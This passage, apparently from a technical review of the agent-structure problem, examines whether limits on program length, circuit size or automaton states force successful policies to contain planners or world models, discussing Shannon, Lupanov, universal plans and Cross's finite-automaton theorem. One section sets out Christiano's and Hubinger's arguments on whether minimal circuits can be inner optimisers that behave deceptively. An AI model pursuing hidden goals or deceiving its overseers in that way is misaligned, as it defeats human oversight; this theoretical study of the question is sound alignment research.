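The objection is correct about the spectrum but has little effect on the bound, which needs a sharp definition only of a full lookup table, where every tested input has its own row. It does weaken the conclusion, because "not a lookup table" covers nearly everything, including a program that computes half its answers and looks up the rest. It also covers the trial-and-error program, which is the case that should interest people working on the agent-structure problem, because generating candidates and testing them is a simple form of search. So a size limit allows search but does not require it.

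Another commenter asked about tables that first pass the input through a hash function, a rule that turns each input into a short number. The commenter suggested that the number of distinct outputs gives a more robust lower bound on the size of such tables, and Harwood agreed. But this bound is nearly useless for policies, because a policy may have very few actions. In Altair's formalism it has two, so the bound is only two entries.

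A third objection was that it almost never matters whether a program is a table as much as which algorithm it runs. Tyler Tracy's classification of program structures is an attempt to say more about the algorithm. He borrows four kinds of agent program from a standard AI textbook:

- A table-based program looks up its action from the whole history of observations.
- A reflex program interprets the current observation and applies fixed rules to it.
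- A model-based program keeps an internal state, updates it after each observation, and applies rules to that state.
- A utility-based program is a model-based one whose rules search over plans for the one with the highest utility.

Tracy worries most about utility-based programs, since they may pursue their goals in ways nobody foresaw. His tests work well for the simpler kinds. Program length separates lookup tables from the other kinds, as in his example of adding ten-digit numbers. Memory separates reflex programs from model-based ones, because a reflex program cannot repeat the previous number it was given. But he has no test that detects a search over plans. He says that if a program wins at Mario Kart, it is unclear whether it tracks the other players and plans ahead or just reacts.

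Tracy's most instructive example is an environment that shows a number and offers two buttons, one that raises the number and one that lowers it. He varies the starting number and which button does which. Suppose the number starts at 3, moves by one each time, and has to reach 0. A deterministic reflex program presses the same button whenever it sees a 3. It fails in the version where that button raises the number, because the number would have to pass through 3 again on its way down to 0, and the program would raise it again. A program that succeeds in both versions has to carry some information from one step to the next.

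Tracy concludes that, under a reasonable size limit, a successful program must be model-based. But the program needs only one bit of memory, to record which button raises the number. After that, as he points out, it can react to the current number alone, pressing one button when the number is too low and the other when it is too high. Success in this environment is therefore evidence of a very small world model, but not of a planner.

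### Circuits and Shannon's counting argument

Boolean circuits allow a much more general argument about size. A Boolean circuit takes a fixed number n of input bits and passes them through gates. Each gate computes the AND, OR or NOT of input bits or of the results of earlier gates. The size of the circuit is its number of gates. If the circuit is a policy, the input bits are the observations so far and the output is the action. Because n is fixed, each length of history needs its own circuit.

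The light-switch policy has to compute whether the number of flips is odd. It can combine the first two reports with an exclusive-or (which is 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1), combine the result with the third report, and so on. This takes 19 exclusive-ors, each made of four AND, OR and NOT gates, for a total of 76 gates. The obvious table circuit has a separate group of gates for each of the 524,288 histories with an odd number of flips, for a total of about 10.5 million gates. Jukna (2012), in *Boolean Function Complexity*, shows that no circuit of this form can compute this with fewer groups.

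Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that functions with small circuits are extremely rare. His method was to count. A function of n bits assigns 0 or 1 to each of 2^n inputs, so there are 2^(2^n) functions. To describe a circuit with S gates, one chooses for each gate one of three operations and two sources, which may be any of the S gates, the n inputs, or the constants 0 and 1. One also chooses which gate gives the output. There are therefore at most

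3^S · (S + n + 2)^(2S) · S

descriptions. Renumbering the gates does not change the function, so one can divide by S!, the number of ways to number them. Beame (2008), in *Circuit Size versus Uniform Complexity*, simplifies the result to at most (12eS)^(S+1) functions, where e is about 2.718. This number stays far below 2^(2^n) until S is about 2^n/n.

For n = 20, 2^n/n is about 52,000 gates. Circuits with 50,000 gates compute fewer than 2^1,032,000 of the 2^1,048,576 functions, so fewer than one function in 2^16,000 has a circuit that small. Oleg Lupanov proved in 1958 that every function has a circuit of about 2^n/n gates, with a correction that becomes negligible as n grows. Almost all functions therefore need circuits about as large as the hardest function does.

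Lupanov's circuit is itself a compressed table. It cuts the list of outputs into short strips, computes each possible pattern once, and reuses it wherever it occurs. So for a typical function, no circuit is much smaller than a compressed table. If a policy's circuit is far smaller than 2^n/n, the policy's behaviour must have some regularity that almost all functions lack. This result is firmer than Harwood's because it doesn't depend on what counts as a table.

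The argument leaves open what the regularity is. The light-switch circuit is tiny, and its intermediate results track one fact about the world, whether the light is on after each report, but nothing in it compares actions. A constant policy needs no gates. Counting functions cannot distinguish a small planner from a small reflex program, because it doesn't involve examining how any particular circuit works. Jukna warns that small circuits may use "deep, devious, and fiendishly clever ideas", so they may not contain recognisable parts.

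To prove that the smallest planner for a particular task is smaller than any successful circuit without a planner, we would need a lower bound on the size of the circuits without planners. Such bounds are very hard to prove. Jukna wrote in 2012 that complexity theorists still could not prove that any explicitly described function of the kind they study needs circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates whose size grows faster than linearly in the number of inputs n, even though almost all functions need exponentially large ones.

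Circuit size also differs from program length in that it takes running time into account. According to a theorem in Beame's lecture, a program that runs for T steps can be turned into a circuit with on the order of T log T gates. A size limit on circuits would therefore count against Flint's entangled planner, whose loop is short but wasteful. It would also count against ordinary planners. A program that tries every sequence of 20 two-way moves can be very short, but a circuit that checks each sequence separately has more than a million gates. Lupanov's formula gives about 52,000 gates for a table that handles any 20-bit input, so a limit between the two would exclude the brute-force planner and allow the table. Planners that reuse partial results can be much smaller, so a limit on gates may still favour planning in some tasks. But the choice between counting bits and counting gates can determine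 which kind of structure the limit favours.

### The dispute over universal plans

Researchers in AI planning had a similar argument in the late 1980s. Marcel Schoppers had proposed that robots in unpredictable surroundings use universal plans, which map every situation a robot might meet to an action, so that it never has to stop and plan. Matthew Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*, objected with a version of Shannon's count. With *n* yes-or-no sensors and *a* actuators there are (2^a)^(2^n) universal plans, but at most 16^g · (g + n)^(2g+a) circuits with *g* gates. A typical universal plan therefore needs a number of gates that grows exponentially with the number of sensors. Even a circuit that only decides whether to act at all needs exponentially many gates, so settling for roughly the right action does not help. His example was stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake",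 in a world with more than 9!, or 362,880, possible situations.

This argument is weak because nobody wants a robot to carry out a typical function. Ginsberg himself saw that a computer running a planner is also a collection of gates, so the same count would seem to prove that planning is impossible. He wrote that his only reason for thinking otherwise was a belief that machines could copy the way people work out what to do, which depends on the world being fairly predictable. But a predictable world helps reactive systems too. Schoppers replied that planning problems have structure that small universal plans can exploit.

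David Chapman's *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989) answered with a working program, Blockhead, which solves the fruitcake problem efficiently. The number of possible situations was therefore a poor guide to the task's difficulty. Blockhead's design resembled that of Pengi, an earlier system that Ginsberg had classed as an approximate universal plan, though Chapman denied that Ginsberg's criticism applied to Pengi.

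Later work replaced typical functions with actual planning problems. Selman (1994), in *Near-Optimal Plans, Tractability, and Reactivity*, studied worlds of stackable blocks. *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (Jonsson and Bäckström, 1996) reports his theorem that, unless NP is contained in P/poly, there is a blocks-world goal for which no universal plan of polynomial size and running time always produces the shortest sequence of actions. Polynomial means growing no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and P/poly is the class that polynomial-size circuits can solve. Most complexity theorists doubt that P/poly contains NP, because that would make many complexity classes they believe to be distinct equal.

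Jonsson and Bäckström dropped the demand for the shortest route and proved, under a similar assumption, that for some planning problems no small and fast universal plan can be relied on to reach the goal. Their proof encodes a logical formula in the starting state. Some actions make a variable true or false, others mark a clause as satisfied, and the goal is to have every clause marked. The goal is reachable exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula, and with n variables it can then be reached in at most 8n³ + 2n steps. Anyone with a small and fast universal plan for this problem could therefore solve satisfiability, one of the hardest problems in NP, by following the plan and seeing whether it reaches the goal.

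Another theorem in the same paper is more relevant to the agent-structure problem. Every planning problem has a complete universal plan if one drops either the size limit or the time limit. Without the size limit, an enormous decision tree can store the right action for every state and return it quickly. Without the time limit, a planner of fixed size can recompute the shortest plan at every step and carry out its first action.

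The plan should be the shortest one, because an agent that replans after each action might otherwise never reach the goal. Jonsson and Bäckström describe a planner whose plans begin with a needless step. When a certain switch is on, it plans to turn the switch off and then achieve the goal, and when the switch is off, it plans to turn it on first. An agent that follows this planner and replans after each action flips the switch forever.

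One construction is a lookup table and the other is a planner. A limit on size alone excludes the table, as people working on the agent-structure problem would like. But Jonsson and Bäckström needed only one example of each kind of success, and they did not show that every small successful program is a planner. When both limits apply, their impossibility result also covers planners.

### Whether the smallest circuit can contain an optimiser

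People who hope for an agent-structure theorem expect that requiring small size will favour agents. Paul Christiano (2018), in *Open question*, hoped for something close to the opposite. Suppose someone searches for an algorithm that has predicted well in the past and uses it to predict the future. The search might find what Christiano calls a daemon, which has goals of its own and predicts well only because good predictors survive. When conditions change, it may stop predicting well. Researchers now usually call daemons inner optimisers.

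Christiano asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a daemon, and he suspected that it cannot. A daemon uses some of its gates to work out whether it should predict well. The answer is always yes during the search, so one could replace this reasoning with a fixed "yes". The new circuit would be smaller, and it could never decide to stop predicting well.

He could not turn this intuition into a proof. Nobody had precise definitions of a daemon or of optimisation, and he expected to find better ones only while working on the problem. The computation might also be too tangled for the natural proof, which would take any circuit with a daemon and build a smaller one without a daemon. If the daemon is cryptographically obfuscated, no efficient procedure can do this. A smaller circuit might still exist, but the proof would have to establish its existence less directly.

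Christiano's hope does not strictly contradict the agent-structure conjecture, because the smallest circuit might contain a planner that pursues the assigned task and has no other goals. But his intuition also applies to planning. If a search always reaches the same answer, a circuit that stores the answer is smaller than one that searches for it. Searching at run time can save gates only when the answers vary, which is also the condition in Wentworth's informal argument for expecting search.

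Evan Hubinger's reply in 2019 makes use of this variety. He treats each task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a distribution of starting states and a reward. A policy counts as deceptive if there is some state in which it shows deceptive behaviour. The argument goes like this:

1. Assume there is a set of tasks for which the smallest circuit with an average reward of at least B works by searching for a good policy and then running it.
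2. Assume that on at least one of these tasks the search finds a deceptive policy.
3. Build one large task that starts by drawing a task from the set at random.
4. A circuit's expected reward on the large task equals its average reward over the set, so the smallest circuit that achieves B is the same in both cases.
5. When the large task draws the bad task, this circuit behaves deceptively. So there is a single task whose smallest adequate circuit is deceptive.

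All the substance of the argument is in the two assumptions, and the last three steps are routine. As one commenter observed, these steps use no fact about deception and would work for any other property. They also don't use the fact that the circuit searches.

To support the assumption about search, Hubinger points to tasks such as classifying an image according to given training data, where the best method people have is to train a model. He concedes that for a few such tasks the smallest circuit would probably be a lookup table. But the table needs more resources with every task added, while the resources a learning algorithm needs per task stay the same, so with enough tasks learning should do better. A sceptical reader thought that a fast program would more likely identify the task and then run a policy already built in for it. Hubinger answered with the example of finding the lowest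 point of an arbitrary convex (bowl-shaped) function. He would be surprised if anything beat gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a step downhill. The reader agreed that a table would do worse, but expected a combination of good heuristics to outperform a general search.

The assumption about deception is based on a gap in Christiano's intuition. Selection for small size applies to the whole circuit, including its search procedure, but the policies that the procedure finds need not be small. For example, a procedure that selects for simple policies might find one that contains wasteful and deceptive reasoning.

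Hubinger assumes that the smallest circuit that performs well on average over a varied set of tasks contains a search process. This is nearly the agent-structure conjecture for circuits. He gives reasons to believe it for some sets of tasks but does not prove it for any. His result therefore shows what would follow if small circuits did search, and is not evidence that they do.

### Where to set the limit

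Nobody seems to have stated a full agent-structure conjecture for circuits. Altair would accept circuits as policies, but he has no definition of agent structure to apply to them, and Hubinger does not define "search" formally. The nearest precise statement is a conjecture in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, which is not about agents. It says that if a reversible circuit has a certain property that a random one would be extremely unlikely to have, then a short string of advice can express the structure that explains why. One could try the same idea on policies, with success in many environments as the unlikely property. But a short explanation of success need not mention a model or a planner. The full explanation for the light-switch circuit's success is that it computes whether the number of flips is odd.

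A conjecture for circuits would also have to fix the size limit, and the light-switch task shows that a limit can be too small or too large. Consider the claim that every perfect policy within the limit is an agent. The right action depends on all 20 reports, and a circuit of two-input gates needs at least 19 gates to use 20 inputs. With a limit of 18 gates, no perfect policy qualifies, so the claim is vacuously true. With a limit of 76, the chain of exclusive-ors qualifies and the claim is false. Once the limit reaches the size of Lupanov's packed table, every function of 20 bits qualifies, because each can be written as such a table. No limit makes the claim true except vacuously, because the task is too easy to need a planner.

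Hard tasks have the opposite problem. If the usual beliefs about complexity are right, no complete policy for Jonsson and Bäckström's planning problems has both polynomial size and polynomial running time. Any claim about the structure of complete policies within these limits is therefore vacuously true, however large the polynomial.

In practice nobody tests a policy on every history, and a lookup table that covers only the tested histories can fit in a much smaller circuit. Jukna reports that for any N inputs and any required outputs, some circuit with about N/log₂ N gates, plus a number proportional to n, gives the right output on all of them. For a million tests, the main term is about 50,000 gates, however long the histories are. When the histories are long, the circuit first compresses each input with a few parity checks (tests of whether a chosen set of its bits contains an odd number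 of 1s), which are selected so that no two tested inputs become the same. It then looks up the result. This is the hashed table that Harwood's commenter had in mind.

The size limit has to be below roughly N/log₂ N to exclude a lookup table. Like Altair's cap, it also has to be large enough to admit an agent, and nobody has defined "agent". More tests raise the upper end of this range, and harder tasks raise the lower end. Giving simple environments more weight also affects the range, because a policy can then score well by memorising a few of the heaviest ones. Even if there is a workable limit, a policy within it may have no structure that people can see, because obfuscation can hide how a program works while increasing its size only polynomially.

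## Finite automata in growing environments

Altair's idea was to exclude lookup tables by requiring robustness. Winter Cross, a mathematician on Dovetail's research fellowship, turned this idea into a theorem in *Robust finite policies are nontrivially structured* (2026). The policies are finite automata, machines that read a string one symbol at a time and move between finitely many internal states. Unlike the arguments about programs and circuits, the theorem doesn't require specifying the policy's size. Its conclusion is that a sufficiently robust policy must have a certain kind of loop in its state diagram. The last step of the proof contains an error, but a slightly weaker conclusion still holds.

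### Why tables fall behind

Cross starts with a sequence of environments E₁, E₂, E₃, …. Each is a finite controlled Markov process, which is a Markov decision process without a reward. Each environment contains all the states and transitions of the one before it. The new states form a layer around the old environment, and a run that starts in an old state can never enter the new layer.

Each environment Eₙ also has a finite set of goals Gₙ, which includes the goals of the smaller environments. A goal can be any condition on the course of a run, provided that every policy π and starting state s give it a definite probability of success, P(g | π, s). At each step the policy receives the goal and the history so far, like the goal-conditioned policies in the theorems on finite Markov environments. Its performance is the sum of its success probabilities over all starting states and goals:

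perfₙ(π) = Σ P(g | π, s), summed over every s in Eₙ and every g in Gₙ.

This sum never falls as n grows, because existing pairs of starting state and goal keep their probabilities. The sum is at most the number of pairs.

We can't infer anything about a policy's structure from a high score in any single environment, because for every finite environment some finite table scores arbitrarily close to the best possible. Cross therefore looks at how fast the score grows with n. One policy is more robust than another if its score grows faster in big-O terms, which ignore constant factors, so n² grows faster than n but 2n does not. The scores of the least robust policies eventually stop growing, while those of the most robust grow in proportion to the number of pairs.

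Now take a lookup-table policy T that has m rows and takes the action d on every unlisted input. Compare it with the constant policy that always takes d. Each row of the table lists one input, which includes a starting state and a goal, so at most m pairs of starting state and goal appear anywhere in the table. If a run begins from any other pair, no input in that run is ever in the table, because the starting state and goal remain part of the input throughout. T then takes d at every step and has exactly the constant policy's chance of success. For each pair that does appear in the table, T can gain at most 1. So for every n,

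perfₙ(T) ≤ perfₙ(d) + m.

Since m stays fixed as n grows, the table's score grows no faster than the constant policy's. A policy whose score grows faster than every constant policy's is therefore not a lookup table, however many rows the table is allowed. This half of the argument is sound and would work for any kind of machine.

### Classifiers and their loops

To draw conclusions about structure, Cross assumes that every policy runs on a deterministic finite classifier. This has a finite set of states, a finite input alphabet, a start state, a rule that gives the next state for each state and symbol, and an output for each state. The classifier reads the whole string and returns the output of the state it ends in. A Moore machine also attaches outputs to states, but it emits one at every step. To use a classifier as a policy, one uses actions as the outputs and chooses an encoding that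 gives each pair of history and goal its own string.

A lookup table is easy to build in this form. A table that lists actions for the four strings 00, 01, 10 and 11 can be a tree with a start state, two states for the first symbol and four for the second. All longer strings lead to one more state, which gives the default action and is absorbing, meaning that the machine never leaves it. Cross calls a classifier atomic if it behaves like some lookup-table policy, because such a machine need not use any feature that inputs share, such as containing 101 or having an even number of 0s.

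The definition concerns only behaviour, so an atomic classifier need not look like a tree. The claim about structure is based on what a non-atomic classifier must contain. If a policy is not a lookup table, it must assign infinitely many inputs to each of at least two actions. At least one action has infinitely many inputs, because there are infinitely many inputs and finitely many actions. If all the other actions together had only finitely many, the policy could be written as a lookup table that lists those inputs and uses the first action as the default.

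A machine with finitely many states can send infinitely many strings to an action only if some of those strings take it round a loop. Cross takes a loop for each of the two actions and argues that the loops must be distinct because their states have different actions attached. This doesn't follow, because a loop can lead to a state without passing through it. Suppose a machine outputs "wait" in its start state and stays there while it reads 0s. A 1 moves it to a "left" state, a 2 moves it to a "right" state, and any further symbol moves it from either of these to an absorbing "wait" state. Infinitely many strings then lead to "left" and infinitely many to "right" because of the same loop at the start state, and no loop passes through a state with either action.

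That machine still has two loops, counting the one on the absorbing state. *Realizability for Finite State Reactive Agents*, another post from the Dovetail fellowship, uses a simpler machine with only one. It has two states, ignores its input, and alternates between two actions, taking one after an odd number of symbols and the other after an even number. Infinitely many inputs therefore lead to each action, but both states lie on a single loop, which refutes the claim that there must be two loops.

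What does follow is that the classifier must have at least one of these features:

- two absorbing states
- a loop that passes through several states
- a self-loop on a state that is not absorbing.

Cross gives these as ways in which the two supposed loops might appear. The list is complete, and the proof does not require finding two loops. Suppose a classifier with q states has none of the three features, ignoring states it can never reach. Then its only loops are self-loops on absorbing states, and it has at most one absorbing state. A string of q symbols takes the machine through q + 1 states, counting the start, so some state must occur twice. The path between the two occurrences is a loop, so the repeated state is the absorbing one. Every string of q or more symbols therefore ends in the same state and gets the same action. Only finitely many strings are shorter, so the classifier behaves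 like a lookup table.

Automata theorists already had the two-output version of this result. In *On the structure and syntactic complexity of generalized definite languages*, Iván and Nagy-György (2013) consider sets of strings that are finite or leave out only finitely many strings, which is what a lookup table with two actions produces. They note that a set is of this kind exactly when its minimal automaton does not have two different states that each lie on a loop. The alternating machine has two such states, both on the same loop. Cross's proof should therefore have required two different states that lie on loops, rather than two loops.

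The minimal automaton is the smallest one with a given behaviour, and it is unique apart from the names of its states. The restriction to minimal automata matters because a larger automaton can have loops that don't affect its behaviour. For example, if both states of the alternating machine output "wait", it has a loop through several states but is a constant policy. So a robust policy must have one of the three features, but a policy with one of them may be no better than a table.

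The uniqueness of minimal automata is close to what Tracy wanted from a stricter language for programs. However, a planner and a precomputed policy that behave alike have the same minimal automaton, so a definition of structure based only on minimal automata can never establish that a system plans. A definition based on the automaton as it was built has to distinguish useful parts from pointless ones, which the three features do not do.

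### A robust policy that copies a signal

A policy can pass Cross's test without containing anything like a planner. Suppose that for every pattern of 0s and 1s of length 1 to n, environment Eₙ contains a corridor with one cell for each symbol and an exit at the end. Each cell shows its symbol as a signal. Of the two actions, 0 and 1, the one that matches the signal moves the policy forward, and the other leads to a dead end. The only goal is to get from a corridor's entrance to its exit.

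The constant policy 0 succeeds only in corridors whose pattern is all 0s, which account for n of the 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 patterns of length 1 to n. A policy that copies the current signal succeeds in every corridor.

| Policy | Corridors completed at n = 10 | In general |
|---|---|---|
| Always take action 0 | 10 | n |
| Table with m rows and default 0 | at most 10 + m | at most n + m |
| Repeat the first signal for ever | 20 | 2n |
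| Copy the current signal | 2,046 | 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 |

The copying policy outgrows both constant policies, so it is not a table. If the encoding puts the current signal last, the classifier needs only two states, one for strings that end in 0 and one for strings that end in 1. Cross uses this kind of machine to illustrate the definition of a classifier. Each state has a self-loop but is not absorbing, as the repaired theorem allows. The policy needs no memory of earlier cells and never compares one action with another. It succeeds because the signal in this environment is always the right action, which fits Cross's interpretation of the loops as evidence that a policy exploits some useful pattern. But exploiting a pattern is a much weaker property than having a model or a plan.

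The policy that repeats the first signal is not a table either, because infinitely many inputs lead to each action. If the first signal is also the first symbol of the string, a classifier for this policy needs a start state and two absorbing states. The policy shows that the theorem holds in only one direction. Its score of 2n grows at the same rate as a constant policy's, so a growth test does not detect that it is more than a table.

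In *Syntactic Complexity of Finite/Cofinite, Definite, and Reverse Definite Languages*, Brzozowski and Liu (2012) call a set of strings definite if the last few symbols of a string, up to some fixed number, determine whether it belongs to the set, and reverse definite if the first few do. The copying policy is definite and the repeating policy is reverse definite. Lookup tables correspond to the sets that are both. All three classes are at the bottom of a standard hierarchy of regular languages, so ruling out tables removes only the simplest behaviours.

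The figures also depend on how the goal is defined. Because the performance measure sums over all starting states, the goal has to require a start at the entrance. If reaching the exit from any cell counted as success, the constant policy would succeed from 2,036 cells at n = 10 and the copying policy from 18,434 (excluding runs that start at the exit). The copying policy's count would still grow faster, but its advantage would be a factor of roughly n instead of an exponential one.

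### How the encoding can decide the result

Cross requires only that the encoding give different inputs different strings, so an encoding can do the policy's computation in advance or make it impossible. In the corridors, for example, each cell could be encoded as its corridor's pattern, a separator, a tally of the cell's position and the signal. The second cell of corridor 0110 would then be 0110#||1, and the two-state copying machine could read the answer from the end of the string.

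Without the last symbol, the same cell is 0110#||. Different inputs still have different strings, but no finite classifier can now do much better than a constant policy. Reading a pattern takes a machine with q states from each possible starting state to a particular end state, so a pattern can affect the machine in at most q^q ways. If two patterns of the same length affect it in the same way, the machine takes the same actions in both corridors, because the rest of the input (the tallies, the separators and its own earlier actions) is also the same. The patterns require different actions, so the machine cannot complete both corridors. It therefore completes at most q^q corridors of each length, or n · q^q altogether.

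For a given machine, q^q is fixed, so this growth is linear, as it is for the constant policy. No classifier passes the test, and the theorem holds only vacuously for the corridors, even though the corridors and the performance measure have not changed.

An encoding can also make a task too easy. If it ends each input with the best action for that input, the copying machine is optimal for any task with two actions, including tasks that would otherwise require a planner. The planning would be in the encoding, so examining the classifier would not reveal it. A setting of this kind needs a limit on how much computation the encoding may do, or at least a fixed encoding chosen without regard to the task.

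### When constant policies already do well

The growth test gives no information if a constant policy succeeds in a fixed share of cases. Suppose environment Eₙ has 2n rooms, each with two doors and a sign that shows which door is correct. The left door is correct in half of the rooms. A policy that always goes left succeeds in n rooms, and one that reads the sign succeeds in all 2n. Big-O notation ignores this factor of two, so the constant policy already has the best possible growth rate and the theorem does not apply.

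Cross accepts that a constant policy can be very robust in some environments, but expects more complex policies to do better in structured and complex ones. However, a complex environment does not guarantee them a large advantage. If a single step decides success and there are k actions, some constant policy succeeds in at least 1/k of the winnable cases, however complex the rule for choosing the right action. The growth test works best for tasks such as the corridors, which need many correct actions in a row.

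The proof provides a better measure, the difference between two scores. Its inequality for tables shows that a table with m rows can beat its constant policy by at most m. So if a policy's lead over every constant policy grows without limit, the policy is not a table, even if the ratio between the scores stays the same. The sign-reading policy, which leads by n rooms, and the policy that repeats the first signal, which leads by n corridors, both pass this test. Cross's theorem misses these cases only because it converts the inequality into a statement about growth rates.

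Another problem is that nobody can observe a growth rate. A policy could fail in the first million environments and succeed in all later ones, and a table could do the reverse. Harwood's bound for programs uses a finite number of tests and a known length. Automata allow something similar if one knows the number of states q and counts every string as a possible input. A string of q or more symbols takes the machine round a loop, and repeating the loop gives infinitely many strings with the same action. In a table, only the default action can have infinitely many strings, so two strings of at least q symbols that get different actions are enough to show that the classifier is not atomic. This is far fewer tests than Harwood's bound requires, because an automaton cannot jump straight to a row of a table but must use up states to reach it.

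Identifying the machine, rather than only ruling out candidates, remains difficult even in this small class. *Learning Deterministic Finite-State Machines from the Prefixes of a Single String* (Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara, 2026) studies an observer who sees the inputs and outputs of a single run and cannot restart the machine. It proves that deciding whether some Moore machine with at most a given number of states fits the run is NP-complete, even with two input symbols and two outputs.

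Their proof encodes graph colouring, in which the two ends of every edge must have different colours. The string for each vertex leads the machine into a long chain of states. Two vertices joined by an edge cannot share a chain, because the string for that edge has to produce different outputs after each of them. The machine therefore needs as many chains as the graph needs colours. Long blocks of 0s replace restarts by returning the machine to the same state between vertices. This means an observer may have no efficient way to find the simplest machine that explains a policy's behaviour, at least in the worst case.

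### Extensions and the limits of fixed memory

In one variation that Cross mentions, the environment stays fixed and finite while the number of goals grows, and the proof is unchanged. In another, the environments share no states instead of being nested, and the proof needs a small change. A table's rows can then refer to only finitely many environments, and in all the others the table performs exactly like its constant policy.

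A similar result holds for pushdown automata, which have a finite set of control states and an unlimited stack of symbols, and can see only the top symbol. This setting is closer to real software. *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* (Koohestani, Li et al., 2025) models AI agents as finite control programs whose memory may be bounded buffers, a call stack, or external memory that the program can read and write.

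Cross suggests deterministic Turing machines as the next step. The repaired argument seems to carry over to them fairly easily, as long as the action depends only on the machine's control state and the machine makes at least one move for every symbol it reads. Because the machine has finitely many control states, it must repeat one on a long enough input, whatever other memory it has. But the result would be less informative than it is for finite automata, because almost every program contains loops, and most of what distinguishes one program from another would be in the stack or on the tape, which the argument doesn't cover.

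More memory is still useful, because a classifier with q states can distinguish at most q kinds of history. *Realizability for Finite State Reactive Agents* shows that a finite machine acting at every step can carry out a policy exactly when the policy has finitely many classes of equivalent histories. Two histories are equivalent if every possible continuation leads to the same later actions. The post gives the example of a machine that tracks a binary number's remainder on division by k. If the remainder so far is r and the next bit is b, the new remainder is (2r + b) mod k, so k states are enough for a number of any length. No finite machine can signal whenever the number of 1s so far is a perfect square, because it would have to keep counting forever.

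For the same reason, a finite automaton cannot remember the layout of every maze in a growing sequence unless the mazes follow a rule that its states can encode. The policy class therefore excludes many of the agents that the conjecture is about, including any that builds a map as large as its environment requires. Having fixed memory in environments that grow without limit favours policies that rely on a simple regularity, as the copying policy does.

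The environment can supply the memory that a finite automaton lacks. If the automaton can leave marks in the environment and read them later, the two together can work like a Turing machine, with the environment as the tape. Trémaux's marks on the floor of a maze are a modest example. A planner could then run on a finite classifier while keeping its map and partial plans in the environment, and anyone who looked for agent-like structure in the classifier alone would miss most of it.

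Cross's other proposed next step is to make stronger assumptions about the environments, so that robust policies need features that act like a world model, a search process or a representation of values. This is more promising for the agent-structure problem. The assumptions would have to exclude environments like the corridors, where the current observation always reveals the right action and a robust policy needs none of these features. Cross's later posts are about simplicity priors and the dangers of unlimited optimisation, and do not continue this proof.

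### Gödel agents and counting states

*Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework* (Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers) models both the agent and the environment as Moore machines, a type of finite automaton. Each machine takes the other's last output as its next input, and the number of states measures each machine's complexity. The aim is to study adaptation and self-improvement in small versions of frameworks that normally use Turing machines, where complexity is much harder to control.

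The agent and environment always step together, so an agent that needs ten steps to work something out produces ten outputs in the meantime, and the environment responds to all of them. In Cross's setting, a classifier can read a history of any length between two actions without penalty. Zimmermann and colleagues' framework penalizes slow deliberation, so it can distinguish an agent that learns to choose better actions from one that learns to choose the same actions sooner.

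An arena consists of a family of agents, a family of environments and a score S(A, E) for each pair. The loss of agent A in environment E is its shortfall from the best score that any agent in the family gets there:

L(A, E) = max S(A′, E) − S(A, E), with the maximum over all agents A′.

A Gödel agent minimizes the largest loss across all environments, and the Gödel loss is that minimum. An agent that does very well in most environments but terribly in one will usually not qualify. If the agent family is finite and the scores are bounded, a Gödel agent exists, even with infinitely many environments. If the agent family is also infinite, there may be no Gödel agent, but there are agents whose largest loss is arbitrarily close to the infimum.

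Scoring an agent over an endless run is awkward because the score usually depends on an arbitrary time limit. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest avoidance goals as one solution, where the agent's score is the probability that it never enters certain states. In their example, an insurance company starts with a capital of 1, collects premiums at a rate of 0.2, and receives a claim every two time units on average, with an average claim of 0.2. Its chance of never going bankrupt is about 96 per cent. Avoidance goals would also be allowed in Cross's setting, which requires only a definite probability of success.

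They also ran a small simulation with 500 random environments of five states each. For each number of agent states from two to eight, they drew 100,000 random agents and ran every agent for 100 steps in every environment. Each step earned a score from 0 to 10 that depended on the environment's state. The estimated Gödel loss fell as the number of agent states rose, but each added state helped less than the last. All the estimates were between 5.4 and 6, so even the best all-round agent did very badly in at least one environment.

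The levelling off may reflect the sampling more than the agents. An agent in this simulation has six possible inputs and four possible outputs. There are 2¹² · 4² = 65,536 possible machines with two states and a fixed start state, fewer than the 100,000 drawn. There are 2¹⁶⁰ with eight states, so a random sample of that size is very unlikely to include the best ones. Zimmermann and colleagues describe the result as preliminary. Random environments also lack the helpful regularities that Wentworth expects of real ones, so a more complex agent may have had little to exploit.

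An arena specifies a policy class, an environment class and a performance measure, but not a definition of structure, which a setting also needs. Zimmermann and colleagues omit this deliberately because they want to characterise agents by what can be observed from outside. Seen this way, they write, a Gödel agent is just a "bit mixer". They regard talk of models and inferences as a way for people to understand the machine, and as unnecessary for finding or building it. To test the agent-structure conjecture, one could add a definition of structure and apply it to the best agents in a small arena. For two-state agents, one could examine all 65,536 machines, although two states are too few to implement much of a planner.

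Counting states is also a questionable measure of complexity for this purpose, because it may greatly overstate Altair's description length. According to *On the Hardness of Learning Regular Expressions* (2025), one can write down an automaton with q states in O(q log q) bits, but this is the length of a full list of transitions, and another language may allow a far shorter description. Çataltepe and Kosoy (2024) point out in *Time complexity for deterministic string machines* that combining n small automata into one can make the number of states grow exponentially in n, while the space needed to store the parts grows only linearly.

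A policy that tracks twenty separate light switches, and must be ready to act on any of them, needs one bit of memory per switch. A short program can update all twenty bits, but as a single automaton the policy has 2²⁰ states. Someone looking for modules in Wentworth's sense would hope to find the twenty parts, but the state count doesn't take this structure into account. A limit on the number of states could therefore exclude a policy with a simple modular design along with lookup tables.

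## Finite Markov environments with many goals

Cross's theorem restricts policies to finite automata and specifies little about their goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) instead specifies the goals in detail and allows any deterministic policy. It proves that if a policy does well on enough of these goals, someone who knows only which actions it takes can approximately calculate the transition probabilities of its environment. This is close to the last claim on Altair's list, that policies that perform well end up containing a model of their particular environment. However, the theorem guarantees only that the model can be recovered from the policy's choices, not that it is a separate part of the policy or that the policy uses it.

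### The environment and the goals

The environment is a controlled Markov process with finitely many states and at least two actions. It is stationary, so the transition probabilities never change, and the policy observes the current state. It is also communicating, meaning that some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other. This assumption rules out irreversible mistakes, so the policy can return to a state and repeat an action as often as a goal requires.

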